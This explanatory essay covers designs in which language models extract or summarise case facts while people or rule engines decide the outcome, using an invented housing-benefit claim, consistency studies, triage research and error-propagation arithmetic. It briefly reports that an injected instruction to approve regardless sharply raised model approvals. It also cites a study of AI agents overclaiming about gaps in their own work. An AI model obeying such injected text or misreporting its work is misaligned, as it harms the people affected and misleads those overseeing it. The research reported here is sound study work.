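# Language models that prepare the case while people or rules decide it

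## What does it mean for a model to prepare a case and not decide it?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply, such as an answer, a translation or a filled-in form. Insurers, public offices and law firms use these models to process files that staff would otherwise read page by page. An organisation can let the model read a file and decide the outcome, or it can have the model only extract the facts or write a summary, and leave the outcome to a member of staff or to a conventional program that applies written rules.

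In the second arrangement, the model carries out only *preparation steps*, in which it extracts, summarises or groups material. A person or a set of rules chooses the outcome in the *decision step*. Extraction turns free text into named fields with values, so that a payslip becomes "income: 1,850 a month". Summarising shortens material and is meant to keep what matters, as when forty pages of medical notes become half a page. Grouping sorts items by similarity. For example, a council that receives 3,000 letters about a planned road might want them in piles on noise, safety and cost.

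*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, treats each decision as a combination of an estimate of how likely the patient is to need emergency care and a value judgement about how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. A preparation step can inform the estimate, but the value judgement belongs to the decision step, whether a nurse makes it on the spot or a legislature made it years ago by writing an income limit into a law.

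### One claim, three designs

In an invented case, Maria Lind applies to her town for housing benefit and sends in a form, two payslips, a bank statement, a tenancy agreement and a covering letter. The outcome depends on five facts.

| Fact | In Lind's file | What the scheme requires |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,850 euros a month | No more than the limit for the household's size |
| Savings | 6,200 euros | No more than 10,000 euros |
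| Household size | 2 (Lind and her son) | Sets the income limit: 1,500 euros for one person, 1,900 for two, 2,200 for three |
| Residence | In the town | In the town |
| Tenancy | In her own name | In the applicant's own name |

She qualifies, by 50 euros a month.

In an *end-to-end design*, the model both reads the case and decides it. The office gives the model the whole file and the text of the scheme. The model writes that the town awards the benefit because household income is below the limit for two people, and the office's software sends the letter and starts the payments.

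In a *recommendation design*, the model gets the same material and produces nearly the same output, "Recommend award" with reasons, but a caseworker then accepts or rejects it. The decision is formally hers, although the case reaches her with the model's recommendation already attached.

In a *split design*, the office asks the model for the five facts, not for an outcome. The model returns five fields, each with the passage that supports it. For household size, the field contains "2" and a line from the covering letter: "my son is at college in the week and home at weekends". A caseworker can then read the fields and decide, or software can compare them with the scheme's limits and decide whether to award the benefit.

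The office can check the quoted passage. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) call this arrangement "Model as Sensor" in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules. The model reports a value and a quotation, ordinary software searches the source for the quoted words, and a rule accepts the value only if the words are there. This catches invented passages but not genuine ones that the model has misread, and Handschuh and colleagues concede that a plausible wrong value can pass every check.

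The case of Lind's son shows how that could happen. Suppose the model takes the line about college to mean that he has moved out. The household then has one member, the limit falls to 1,500 euros, and the claim fails under every design. The end-to-end system sends a refusal. The recommendation system proposes a refusal to the caseworker. In the split design with rules, the software receives a household size of "1" and refuses the claim, correctly applying the scheme to a wrong fact. The preparation step can therefore determine the outcome even when the model doesn't make the decision. But the split design adds a visible "1" in its own field, beside the sentence it came from, before a person or a rule decides the claim.

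The fields also need an entry for facts missing from the file. If Lind had left the savings box blank and enclosed no bank statement, the right entry would be *unknown*, so that the office could write and ask her. Entering zero would let her pass the savings test, a costly mistake for the town if she had 40,000 euros in the bank. Handschuh and colleagues distinguish four results: a failed call to the model, a reply in the wrong format, a judgement the model marked as unclear, and an unknown fact.

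Organisations do not always use "prepare" in this narrow sense. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, describe a British immigration pilot by their company, Aethis, in which the system "prepares eligibility evaluations for solicitor review" and solicitors make the decisions. If the solicitor receives an evaluation that the applicant qualifies, the system has proposed an outcome. That counts as a recommendation design here, even though rules and not a language model produce the proposal, because the classification depends on what the decision-maker receives.

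### Why a rule engine repeats itself and a language model may not

The split design uses a *rule engine*, a program that applies explicit rules to structured facts, to decide Lind's claim. The whole rule for her town fits in a few lines.

```
award the benefit if
    residence is in the town
    and the tenancy is in the applicant's name
    and savings are at most 10,000
    and income is at most the limit for the household size
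```

The idea is much older than language models. As Simpson and colleagues recount, Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into an executable logic program in 1986. Since 2020, government-backed programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany have pursued a similar aim under the name "Rules as Code".

A rule engine gives the same result for the same facts because it uses only those facts and a rule that stays the same until somebody edits it. The number 1,850 is below 1,900 on every run. This guarantees only consistency. If a clerk types 1,090 where the scheme has 1,900, the engine will wrongly refuse Lind every time she applies.

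A language model, by contrast, computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a given text. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When a setting called temperature is above zero, the software picks partly at random, so one run may produce "2" for Lind's household and the next run "1". At zero, it always picks the most probable token. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), this would remove the randomness only if the entire computation stayed fixed, including the hardware and the other requests that the server handles at the same moment.

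On a shared server, the same request is not always computed in the same way. Thinking Machines Lab, a company quoted in Willison (2025), explains that the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load. The size of that batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a very slightly different result. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on the ones before it. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, do not accept a temperature of zero.

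Engineers can remove this source of variation if they accept slower output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a program for running language models, ran about 34 per cent slower on average when set to produce repeatable output. Most users of a commercial model cannot do this, because the supplier runs the server.

How much the answers vary depends heavily on the question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 disputes from American appeal cases in which the judges had split, and asked three models to decide each dispute 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners on different runs for 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o for 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4 per cent. A legal expert who read contradictory pairs of answers found no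 unsound analysis in them; the models had weighed the same arguments differently from one run to the next. These rates are for models from 2024 and for questions on which judges themselves disagreed.

Newer studies of narrower questions found that models changed their answers far less often. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a model judged whether AI agents had been open about the gaps in their own work. The model repeated 774 of these verdicts eight times on identical input, and 91.1 per cent were unanimous. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five models built to return a choice with a probability, sending each the same 50 items twice. Four made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so in 96 per cent of pairs. The labels for contract clauses in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) are closer to Lind's five fields. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave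 inconsistent labels in 6 of 90 cases under one set of conditions and in 9 of 90 under another. The study also warns against reading too much into agreement, since some of the consistent answers repeated the same mistake.

These studies used different tasks as well as different models, so they cannot show that newer models are more consistent on hard questions. They do suggest that a current model usually gives the same answer each time it is asked a clear question, although there is no guarantee that it will.

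A model's results can also change over months. Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 went from 96.6 to 100 per cent correct on their insurance test between March and April 2026, with the same prompt and the same model name. Aethis, which sells a rule-based alternative, has an interest in this finding. Although the change was an improvement, an office that had tested its system in March would have been running a different one in April without notice.

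A split design does not make the model more consistent. If it reads Lind's letter twice, it may still report two different household sizes, and the rule engine will then give two outcomes. But the household size is now recorded in a field that somebody can inspect, store and correct. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for working through legal and other arguments, relies on this kind of inspection. A language model translates a user's plain English into a formal statement, the user reads it and chooses whether to apply it, and a symbolic engine computes what follows. The model's wording can vary without weakening the arrangement, because nothing takes effect until the user has approved the exact statement.

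### Four stages of automation

Engineers were asking which parts of a job to give to a machine long before language models existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions, a scheme researchers still use. Information acquisition is gathering the raw material, information analysis is working out what it means, decision and action selection is choosing what to do, and action implementation is doing it. Each function can be automated to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others.

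| Stage | End-to-end design | Recommendation design | Split design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition (finding the payslips and the figures in them) | Model | Model | Model |
| Information analysis (working out that the household has two members) | Model | Model | Model |
| Decision selection (award or refuse) | Model | Model proposes, caseworker chooses | Caseworker or rule engine |
| Action (letter and payment) | Office software | Office software, once the caseworker agrees | Office software, once the decision exists |

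The three designs differ only in the third row. Later experiments used the same stages to compare how people perform as machines take over more of the work. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a caseworker who used to read files now reads the proposals or fields a model produces.

The four stages separate human work from machine work but do not distinguish one kind of machine from another. A split design that ends in a rule engine is fully automatic at the third stage, just as the end-to-end design is. Taking the decision away from the model therefore does not require giving it to a person, and an office with no caseworkers can do it by using a rule engine.

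Specialists dispute how well the scheme describes real work. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by Kaber, took up his suggestion that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and welcomed his wish to include teamwork and trust. Wickens (2017) answered in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simpler and richer versions of the model could meet some of Kaber's concerns. This dispute is about predicting behaviour, and the stages still describe well enough who does which part of Lind's claim.

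### Dividing the work and handing over the decision

Two design choices tend to occur together, and people often argue about them as if they were one. The first is *decomposition*, which means dividing a task into sub-tasks and handling them separately, regardless of who makes the final decision. The second is whether the model makes that decision.

Lind's town could decompose the task and still have the model decide the outcome. It would send the file to the model five times, asking for one fact each time, then make a sixth call with the five answers and the text of the scheme, asking for the outcome. That is still an end-to-end design. The town next door might send the whole file in a single call, get a one-page summary, and have a caseworker decide from it. Handing over the decision splits the task once, just before the outcome, but the model still does its part in a single call.

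Dividing the work and letting the model decide are separate choices, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other. If six calls produce fewer wrong awards than one, the town has learned that dividing the work helped, but not whether the model should decide. If it replaces a single call with five extractions and a rule engine, and the error rate falls, the cause could be either the division of the work or the use of rules to decide. The reasons for the two choices also differ. Dividing the work is justified only if it improves accuracy or lowers cost, which depends partly on how mistakes in the five fields combine. A town might take the final step away from the model even if accuracy falls somewhat, because it wants an official who can answer for the refusal.

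## Why take the decision away from a model that could make it?

Organisations give five main reasons for having a person or a rule engine make a decision even when a model could. They want to trace each decision to a rule and a fact, let the person affected challenge the stated reason for it, reach the same result whenever the same case comes up, find the faulty part when something goes wrong, and have someone accountable choose which kind of error to risk. There is a serious objection to each reason, and some of the reasons would no longer be convincing if models became accurate enough.

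### A ground to trace and contest

When the rule engine wrongly refuses Lind, its record contains the rule she failed (income above the limit for her household's size), the facts it used (1,850 euros, one member) and the sentence about her son from which the model took the household size. Anyone who doubts the refusal can trace it to that sentence. An end-to-end model can also write a letter giving reasons, but those reasons may not describe what produced the refusal. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, reports him saying that a model writes plausible legal arguments, but that it is unclear whether they actually led to its decision.

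The trail goes back only as far as the field "household size: 1", though. How the model got from the letter to "1" is as obscure as how it would have got to "refuse". Only a rule engine gives a complete trail from the fields to the outcome. If a caseworker decides, the trail is weaker still, because people also give reasons that differ from their motives. Posner described a gap between how judges justify decisions in public and how they reach them.

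Lind can also see from the same record what to contest. She can send proof that her son still lives with her, the office can change "1" to "2", and the engine will award the benefit. If an end-to-end system gave household size as its reason, she could send the same proof, but nobody could promise that correcting the fact would change the result. *What is it like to be a Judge*, a preprint on giving judicial authority to AI, adds that the developer may retrain or replace the model before the appeal. An office that runs its own model could keep a copy, but a customer of a commercial service may be unable to, whereas either could easily keep a dated copy of a short rule.

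A stated ground can also be too narrow. Suppose Lind's complaint is that she pays for her son's room at college, which leaves her poorer than the income limit assumes. The scheme has no field for this, so she can't raise it even by correcting all five facts. She needs someone with discretion to read her letter, though the law may not entitle her to that. An end-to-end model would at least have had the relevant sentence in its input.

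### The same case and the same result

Two applicants in the same circumstances will write different letters. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) measured how much that matters when a model decides. He had two models rewrite each of a set of Americans' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Two were language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and the third was Jev, which returns a probability for each option.

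In the final test, on 1,000 new complaints, those written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but no gap between groups in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point. Decisions on individual complaints varied more. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3 per cent with GPT-5-mini and 2.6 to 3.3 per cent with Jev. With GPT-5-mini, 22.9 per cent of complaints won money in some styles but not in others.

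Some rewrites had changed a fact by accident. Two other models checked the rewrites and flagged material changes in 3.3 and 11.7 per cent of them, but most of the disagreement remained when Priest excluded the flagged versions. He also tried rewriting every complaint into one plain style before the decision. This removed most of the gaps by education and status in GPT-4o-mini's decisions, but did not make individual decisions measurably more stable. All of this evidence comes from small or older language models and one specialised system, so the rates may not hold for current leading models.

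These results support taking the decision away from the model only if extraction is less sensitive to wording than deciding is, which Priest did not test. A model asked whether a complaint documents an error by the bank might also change its answer when the grammar changes, and the rule engine would then work from the changed answer. Handing the decision to people may be no better. Posner described an experiment in which judges and models decided which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and correctly.

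Consistency also has limited value by itself, since some of the consistent answers in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* were wrong. Still, people object to arbitrary decisions even when they are no less accurate. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall James Shull, an American judge who settled a hard custody case by tossing a coin. If the arguments were balanced, the coin was as accurate as a considered choice, but legal opinion treats such a toss as serious misconduct.

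### Does a moving story sway the model?

A rule engine has no field for a hardship story, but a model deciding the case reads the story along with everything else. If such stories changed the model's decisions, that would be a good reason to take the decision away from it. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested this with nine invented cases in grade appeals, lending and emergency triage, all with explicit rules.

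In one case, a lender requires a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672, so the right answer is refusal. One version adds a story that vividly describes insecure housing and personal danger. Another adds a neutral passage of about the same length about, for example, a botanical garden. A third has no story and raises the score to 700, so the right answer becomes approval. The researchers wrote the stories at three levels of emotional intensity, in both fluent and broken prose, and ran each emotional and neutral version 20 times on eight models.

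The emotional stories changed the approval rate by an average of −0.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Chun and Elkins express the effect as Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions, and obtain 0.003. They cite values of 0.3 to 0.8 for people, equivalent to a rise from 50 per cent to between about 65 and about 86 per cent.

However, nobody gave these nine cases to people. The human figures come from earlier research on framing, including 48 studies of jurors whom judges had told to disregard inadmissible evidence. The claim that models are about a hundred times less susceptible therefore rests on a comparison of different tasks. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) provides a more direct comparison, using one older model, GPT-4o. They gave it a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already tested on 31 American federal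 judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model and sympathy for the defendant did not, while sympathy influenced the judges only marginally.

The result is less secure when the rules are less clear. When Chun and Elkins put the story among the facts and removed the rule that excluded it, approvals rose by 2.4 points (interval −1.1 to +5.8), so a modest effect is possible. In one case, which depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the shift was 8.2 points (interval −1.5 to +17.9). An additional set of immigration cases showed a small but detectable shift of 0.8 points.

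A model can also ignore a story and still judge badly. When the researchers changed the facts so that the outcome should change, the models responded correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, but only 44.1 and 55.3 per cent in two grade appeals that depended on documentation. A blunt instruction to approve regardless, placed before the rules, raised approvals from 33.8 to 84.8 per cent. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was essentially unaffected.

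When the rules are explicit, then, susceptibility to emotion is a poor reason to take the decision from a model, and a worse reason to give it to a caseworker. Emotional stories cannot sway a rule engine, but they barely swayed the models either. The argument may be stronger under vague standards such as "substantial progress", where there is less evidence and a rule engine is hard to write. Among Chun and Elkins's matched pairs, 2.9 per cent of decisions differed between the emotional and neutral versions, in both directions. This does not contradict Priest, who also found that individual results changed while averages barely moved.

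### Locating a fault

Suppose Lind's town discovers that it has wrongly refused 200 families. In a split design, staff can compare the stored fields with the files, and the stored rule with the scheme. If a clerk mistyped a limit, staff can correct it and run every case again. If the model misread letters about students, they can rewrite the question about household size and test it on files they have checked by hand. In an end-to-end system, they would make that correction in the prompt for the whole decision, which might also change how the model treats savings or tenancy. Developers who train models have a similar reason to check steps separately.

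Some mistakes come from gaps in the scheme's definitions rather than from the model or the engine. For example, the scheme may not say whether a son who comes home at weekends is a member of the household. The model's "1" would then be a defensible reading, and the engine would apply the limit correctly.

Engineers can also look for faults in an end-to-end model without taking the decision away from it. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* does this for emergency triage by separately asking a model what is likely and what it would do.

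### Recognising an emergency and choosing what to do

The study starts from a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. The service failed to send more than half of the emergencies to an emergency department, and it told some patients with life-threatening conditions to see a doctor within a day or two. The model might not have recognised the emergencies, or it might have recognised them and applied a poor *decision policy*, the rule that turns an *assessment* of how likely something is into an action.

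The policy depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that a patient needs emergency care, *M* the cost of missing an emergency and *R* the cost of a needless referral. Keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and referring the patient has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *R*. Referral is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*).

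If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referral is a 1/11 risk of an emergency, or about 9 per cent. If a needless referral is ten times as bad as a missed emergency, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Two nurses who both put a patient's risk at 30 per cent would act differently if one used the first threshold and the other used the second.

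The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, tested six models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash) at three levels of reasoning each, for 18 configurations. For each written case, they asked for the probability of an emergency in one query and a yes-or-no decision in another. They compared the answers to work out the cost ratio that best explained each model's decisions. They also repeated the decision query with seven stated cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1.

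The main analysis used 576 case variants, 64 of them emergencies. A wider analysis used 1,248 variants and counted 640 as emergencies, including cases in which doctors were unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department or an appointment within 48 hours.

The models were good at telling emergencies from non-emergencies. In the main analysis, the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, was between 0.95 and 0.99. Guessing would score 0.5. In the wider analysis, the models scored 0.88 to 0.94 at high reasoning. ChatGPT Health had caught only 48 per cent of emergencies and needlessly referred about 10 per cent of the other patients. The researchers told GPT-5-mini, which the service reportedly ran on, that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral. It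 then caught roughly 50 per cent more emergencies, with no increase in needless referrals.

When the researchers stated no priority, the models still behaved as though they had one. Their behaviour implied a moderate to strong weight on safety, depending on the model and the reasoning setting. An organisation that lets a model decide without stating a priority therefore accepts a value judgement that nobody in the organisation made. This is the best evidence for having an accountable person choose the trade-off.

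The policy does not explain the whole failure. Even at the same rate of needless referrals, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, and the researchers could not test the service itself. The starting figure rests on only four vignettes, each in 16 variants, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Those 64 variants are also the emergencies in the main analysis, so the very high scores there depend on four basic cases of asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis.

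Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four vignettes to six models. The models under-triaged 17 per cent of the time in the original multiple-choice format and 50 per cent of the time when they answered patient-style messages in prose. Every under-triaged prose answer advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring scale treated as too slow. Measured decisions can therefore change with the form of the answer, even when the priorities stay the same.

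### Stating the priorities instead

The first remedy in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* is to tell the model in ordinary language how serious each error is. This partly weakens the argument for taking the decision away, because accountability for the trade-off requires a person to set the policy but doesn't require a person or a rule engine to apply it. A hospital's clinical director could decide that one kind of error is ten times as serious as the other, put that ratio in the prompt and take responsibility for it, while the model continued to decide each case.

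The strength of the argument depends on whether the model follows the instruction. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did too when they reasoned before answering, but they barely responded to the ratios with reasoning off or minimal. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction, but by less than the prompt asked, especially at extreme ratios. A director who writes "ten to one" would have to test whether the model applies it.

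The study also describes an alternative in which the model reports only a probability and ordinary software makes the decision, always applying the same chosen threshold. This is close to a split design, although estimating the probability that someone needs emergency care takes far more judgement than determining the number of people in Lind's household.

Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often patients turned out to be emergencies. If a model still ranks patients well by risk, a hospital can compensate by using local cases that clinicians have reviewed to choose its threshold. It should not rely on the model's rating of its own confidence instead. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6 per cent of confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots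 rated as less urgent, so sending low-confidence answers to a clinician would have caught none of these errors.

### If the model were more accurate

We would have to measure whether rules currently make fewer errors than models. But suppose a model did decide more accurately than a caseworker or a rule engine. Locating faults would matter less as they became rare. The same case would usually get the same result when the question had one right answer, and we would no longer worry that a moving story could sway the decision.

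Being able to trace and contest a decision would still matter. An applicant the town correctly refused may want to know which limit she exceeded, and she cannot tell that the refusal is correct until she can check the reason for it. How much accuracy is worth giving up for this remains an open question, since an applicant might reasonably prefer a correct decision that is poorly explained to a wrong one she can trace.

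Better prediction also doesn't remove the need to choose between kinds of error. Even if a model is right that a patient has a 20 per cent risk of needing emergency care, somebody must still decide whether that is enough to refer them. The choice would disappear only if the model could tell for certain who needed emergency care.

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) objects that even if an AI system accurately predicted how a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations among such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. This counts against using a model as judge, but it doesn't clearly favour a rule engine, which doesn't understand the law either. A defender of rules would have to rely on the understanding of the people who wrote them.

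Posner's reason applies to close cases, which neither the rules nor greater accuracy would settle. The University of Chicago Law School reports that he wants "a human to flip the coin" in such cases, so that people can argue about the result. This supports having a person decide, but gives no reason to prefer a rule engine to a model.

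## When does splitting a task lower the error rate?

When Lind's town splits her claim, it asks the model for five facts, and any of the five answers could be wrong. A mistake in one step can pass into the steps that use its output, which is called *error propagation*. Whether splitting the claim leads to fewer wrong decisions depends on how accurate the five answers are and how often a single call would have been wrong.

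### Multiplying the accuracies

If the model reads each fact correctly 98 per cent of the time, and a mistake about one fact does not change the chance of a mistake about another, it reads two facts correctly in 96.0 per cent of files (0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604). Each further fact multiplies the figure by 0.98, which gives 94.1 per cent for three facts, 92.2 for four and 90.4 for five. In general, *n* independent readings, each right with probability *p*, are all right with probability *p*ⁿ.

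Nearly one file in ten therefore has at least one wrong field, but a wrong field doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Lind qualifies only because she passes every test, so a mistake about any of the five facts could lead to her being refused the benefit. Her neighbour also lives with one son but earns 2,000 euros a month, 100 more than the limit for two people. If the model misreads his savings, residence or tenancy, he still fails on income. Only his income and household size are *decision-relevant inputs*, facts whose value could change the outcome given what else is known. The model gets both right in 96.0 per cent of such files, and the refusal is then correct even if it gets the other three facts wrong.

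Applicants must meet every condition of the scheme, so reading mistakes are more likely to cause a wrong decision for people who qualify than for people who don't. Someone who has 40,000 euros in the bank and lives outside the town would get the benefit by mistake only if the model misread both facts, which happens in at most 0.04 per cent of such files.

Mistakes are rarely this independent. A bad scan, for example, can spoil several fields at once. When five facts are each read at 98 per cent accuracy, the share of files with no mistakes can range from 90 per cent, if no file has more than one mistake, to 98 per cent, if all the mistakes fall in the same 2 per cent of files. The figure of 90.4 per cent, which assumes independent mistakes, is therefore close to the worst case.

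### The break-even point

Let *q* be the probability of reaching the right outcome when a single call both reads the file and decides the case. If every misreading of a relevant fact changes the outcome and the rule engine makes no mistakes, the split design reaches the right outcome with probability *p*ⁿ, where *n* now counts only the relevant facts. Its error rate is lower than the single call's when *p*ⁿ > *q*.

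| Relevant facts | Accuracy per fact | Split design right | Single call right | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 90.4% | 88% | Split design |
| 5 | 98% | 90.4% | 93% | Single call |
| 2 | 98% | 96.0% | 93% | Split design |
| 5 | 99% | 95.1% | 93% | Split design |

The single call can also go wrong at several points, because it has to find the five facts and then apply the scheme. If it reads each fact with accuracy *r* and applies the scheme correctly with probability *d*, then *q* = *r*⁵ × *d*. With *r* at 98 per cent and *d* at 97 per cent, the single call is right 87.7 per cent of the time. A correctly written rule engine removes the factor *d*. Asking for the facts in five separate calls helps only if it makes *p* higher than *r*. To test this, researchers have to change only the division of work, as in an experiment on value added tax.

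### Are the parts easier than the whole?

Decision analysts studied this question decades ago, using probabilities that people estimated by judgement. A builder, for example, can directly estimate how likely a project is to finish on time. Or she can estimate how likely the permit is to arrive by June, how likely the project is to finish on time if it does, and how likely if it doesn't, and let a formula combine the three answers. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) used a measurement model from psychology to express the random error of the combined estimate in terms of its parts, and compared it with the error of a direct estimate.

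The standard formula for small independent errors shows why the comparison can go either way. Let *b* be the probability that the permit arrives, and *x* and *y* the probabilities of finishing on time with and without it. The combined estimate is *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y*. If each of the three answers has a random error with standard deviation σ, the variance of the combined estimate is approximately

σ² × [(*x* − *y*)² + *b*² + (1 − *b*)²].

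With *b* = 0.5, if the permit makes little difference (*x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.4), the bracket is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.73σ, which is 27 per cent less random error than a direct estimate with standard deviation σ. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the permit (*x* = 0.95 and *y* = 0.05), the bracket is 1.31 and the error is 14 per cent larger than for the direct estimate. When the permit hardly matters, the builder's two conditional answers are like two guesses at the same number, and averaging them removes some of the error. When it matters a lot, nearly all of any error about the permit carries over into the result. Splitting the task then lowers the error only if the narrower questions are easier, with errors more than about 13 per cent smaller than those of the direct estimate.

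*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments of this kind, in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. Their decomposed answers were more consistent across repeats of the questionnaire and more accurate.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found that estimating a quantity in parts and then multiplying them reduced error on some problems and increased it on others. They collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems. Decomposition did better than direct guessing on five of the six problems with very large answers and worse on three of the four with small ones. For the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, direct guesses were wrong by a factor of 93 on average and decomposed estimates by a factor of 1.9. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants, direct guesses were wrong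 by a factor of 4.9 and decomposed estimates by a factor of 47.

Splitting the immigration problem failed because people disagreed about each part as widely as they did about the whole, so the parts were no easier to estimate. Multiplying the parts also compounds errors in the same direction. In MacGregor and Armstrong's example, two components that are each 20 per cent too high make the product 44 per cent too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, quotes a review which found that researchers had seldom tested decomposed forecasts against a control group that forecast the whole.

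The same condition applies to Lind's file, although reading a payslip differs from guessing at car accidents because the answer is on the page. "What is the net monthly pay on this payslip?" is probably easier to answer than "Does she qualify?" But "How many people are in the household?" may be nearly as hard as the whole case, and asking it separately doesn't make her letter any clearer.

### Near a cut-off and far from it

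A limit turns a number into a yes or a no, so most small mistakes in the number don't change the result. If the model reads Lind's income of 1,850 euros as 1,845 or 1,855, the engine still awards the benefit. It does the same for any figure up to 1,900, even one as wrong as 185. But if the model reads 1,910, only 60 euros too high, she loses the whole benefit.

How often that happens depends on how far the applicant's income is from the limit. Some applicants have irregular weekly wages, which the model must convert to a monthly figure. Suppose its errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 30 euros, and the limit is 1,900. An applicant who earns 1,700 will practically never be wrongly refused. For Lind, who earns 1,850, the rate is 4.8 per cent, and at 1,895 it is 43 per cent. The model is equally accurate in all three cases. A town that tests its system on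 files with few borderline incomes will therefore underestimate how often it goes wrong in a district where many people earn close to the limit. In clinical risk scores, which add up points and compare the total with a threshold, a small mistake likewise changes the result only when the total is near the threshold.

The size of a mistake in the field can also be a poor guide to its effect. The smallest possible mistake in household size is one person, but counting one person too few lowers Lind's limit by 400 euros, and counting one too many raises it by 300.

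Since the software has both the income and the limit, the town could have a caseworker reread every file with an income within 100 euros of the limit. That would catch Lind's file if the model reported her household size correctly. If the model reported one member, her income would appear to be 350 euros over the limit, and the software would wrongly refuse her without flagging the file for rereading.

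### Reading the same fact three times

The town can also ask for each fact three times and take the majority answer. All three answers are right with probability 0.98³ = 0.9412. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.98² × 0.02 = 0.0576, since any one of the three can be wrong. The majority answer is right with probability 0.9988, so all five facts are right in about 99.4 per cent of files (0.9988⁵). The share of files with an error falls from nearly one in ten to about one in 170.

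Repetition alone doesn't justify splitting, because the town could also repeat the single call. Taking the majority of three such calls raises accuracy from 93 per cent to 98.6 per cent. Reading five facts three times each in separate calls takes 15 calls, and a majority of 15 whole decisions would in theory be wrong about twice in a million. That figure isn't credible, because it assumes that the answers go wrong independently, and a model that reads the same letter 15 times may be misled by the same sentence each time.

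If three readings always share the same mistake, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time, the same as a single reading. Real cases lie between this and fully independent mistakes. Suppose that in 1 per cent of files the wording misleads every reading, and that the rest of the 2 per cent error rate comes from independent slips. Voting removes nearly all the slips but none of the shared mistakes, so each fact is right 98.97 per cent of the time. All five facts are then right in about 95 per cent of files, compared with 99.4 per cent if all mistakes were independent.

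Using several readers may not help much either if they think alike. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives correlations between human experts' judgements of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and concludes that consulting many of them often isn't worthwhile. Some of this agreement may simply come from experts being right together. For the part that is shared error, there is a simple formula. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of *J* judges has error variance

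σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*J*].

With ρ at 0.8, three judges reduce the variance by 13 per cent, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 20 per cent.

Voting can even raise the error rate, because it makes the town more likely to end up with the model's usual answer, including when that answer is wrong. If the line about Lind's son misleads the model six times in ten, the majority of three readings is wrong more often than a single reading. Voting helps only on questions that the model gets right more than half the time.

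### A million steps without an error

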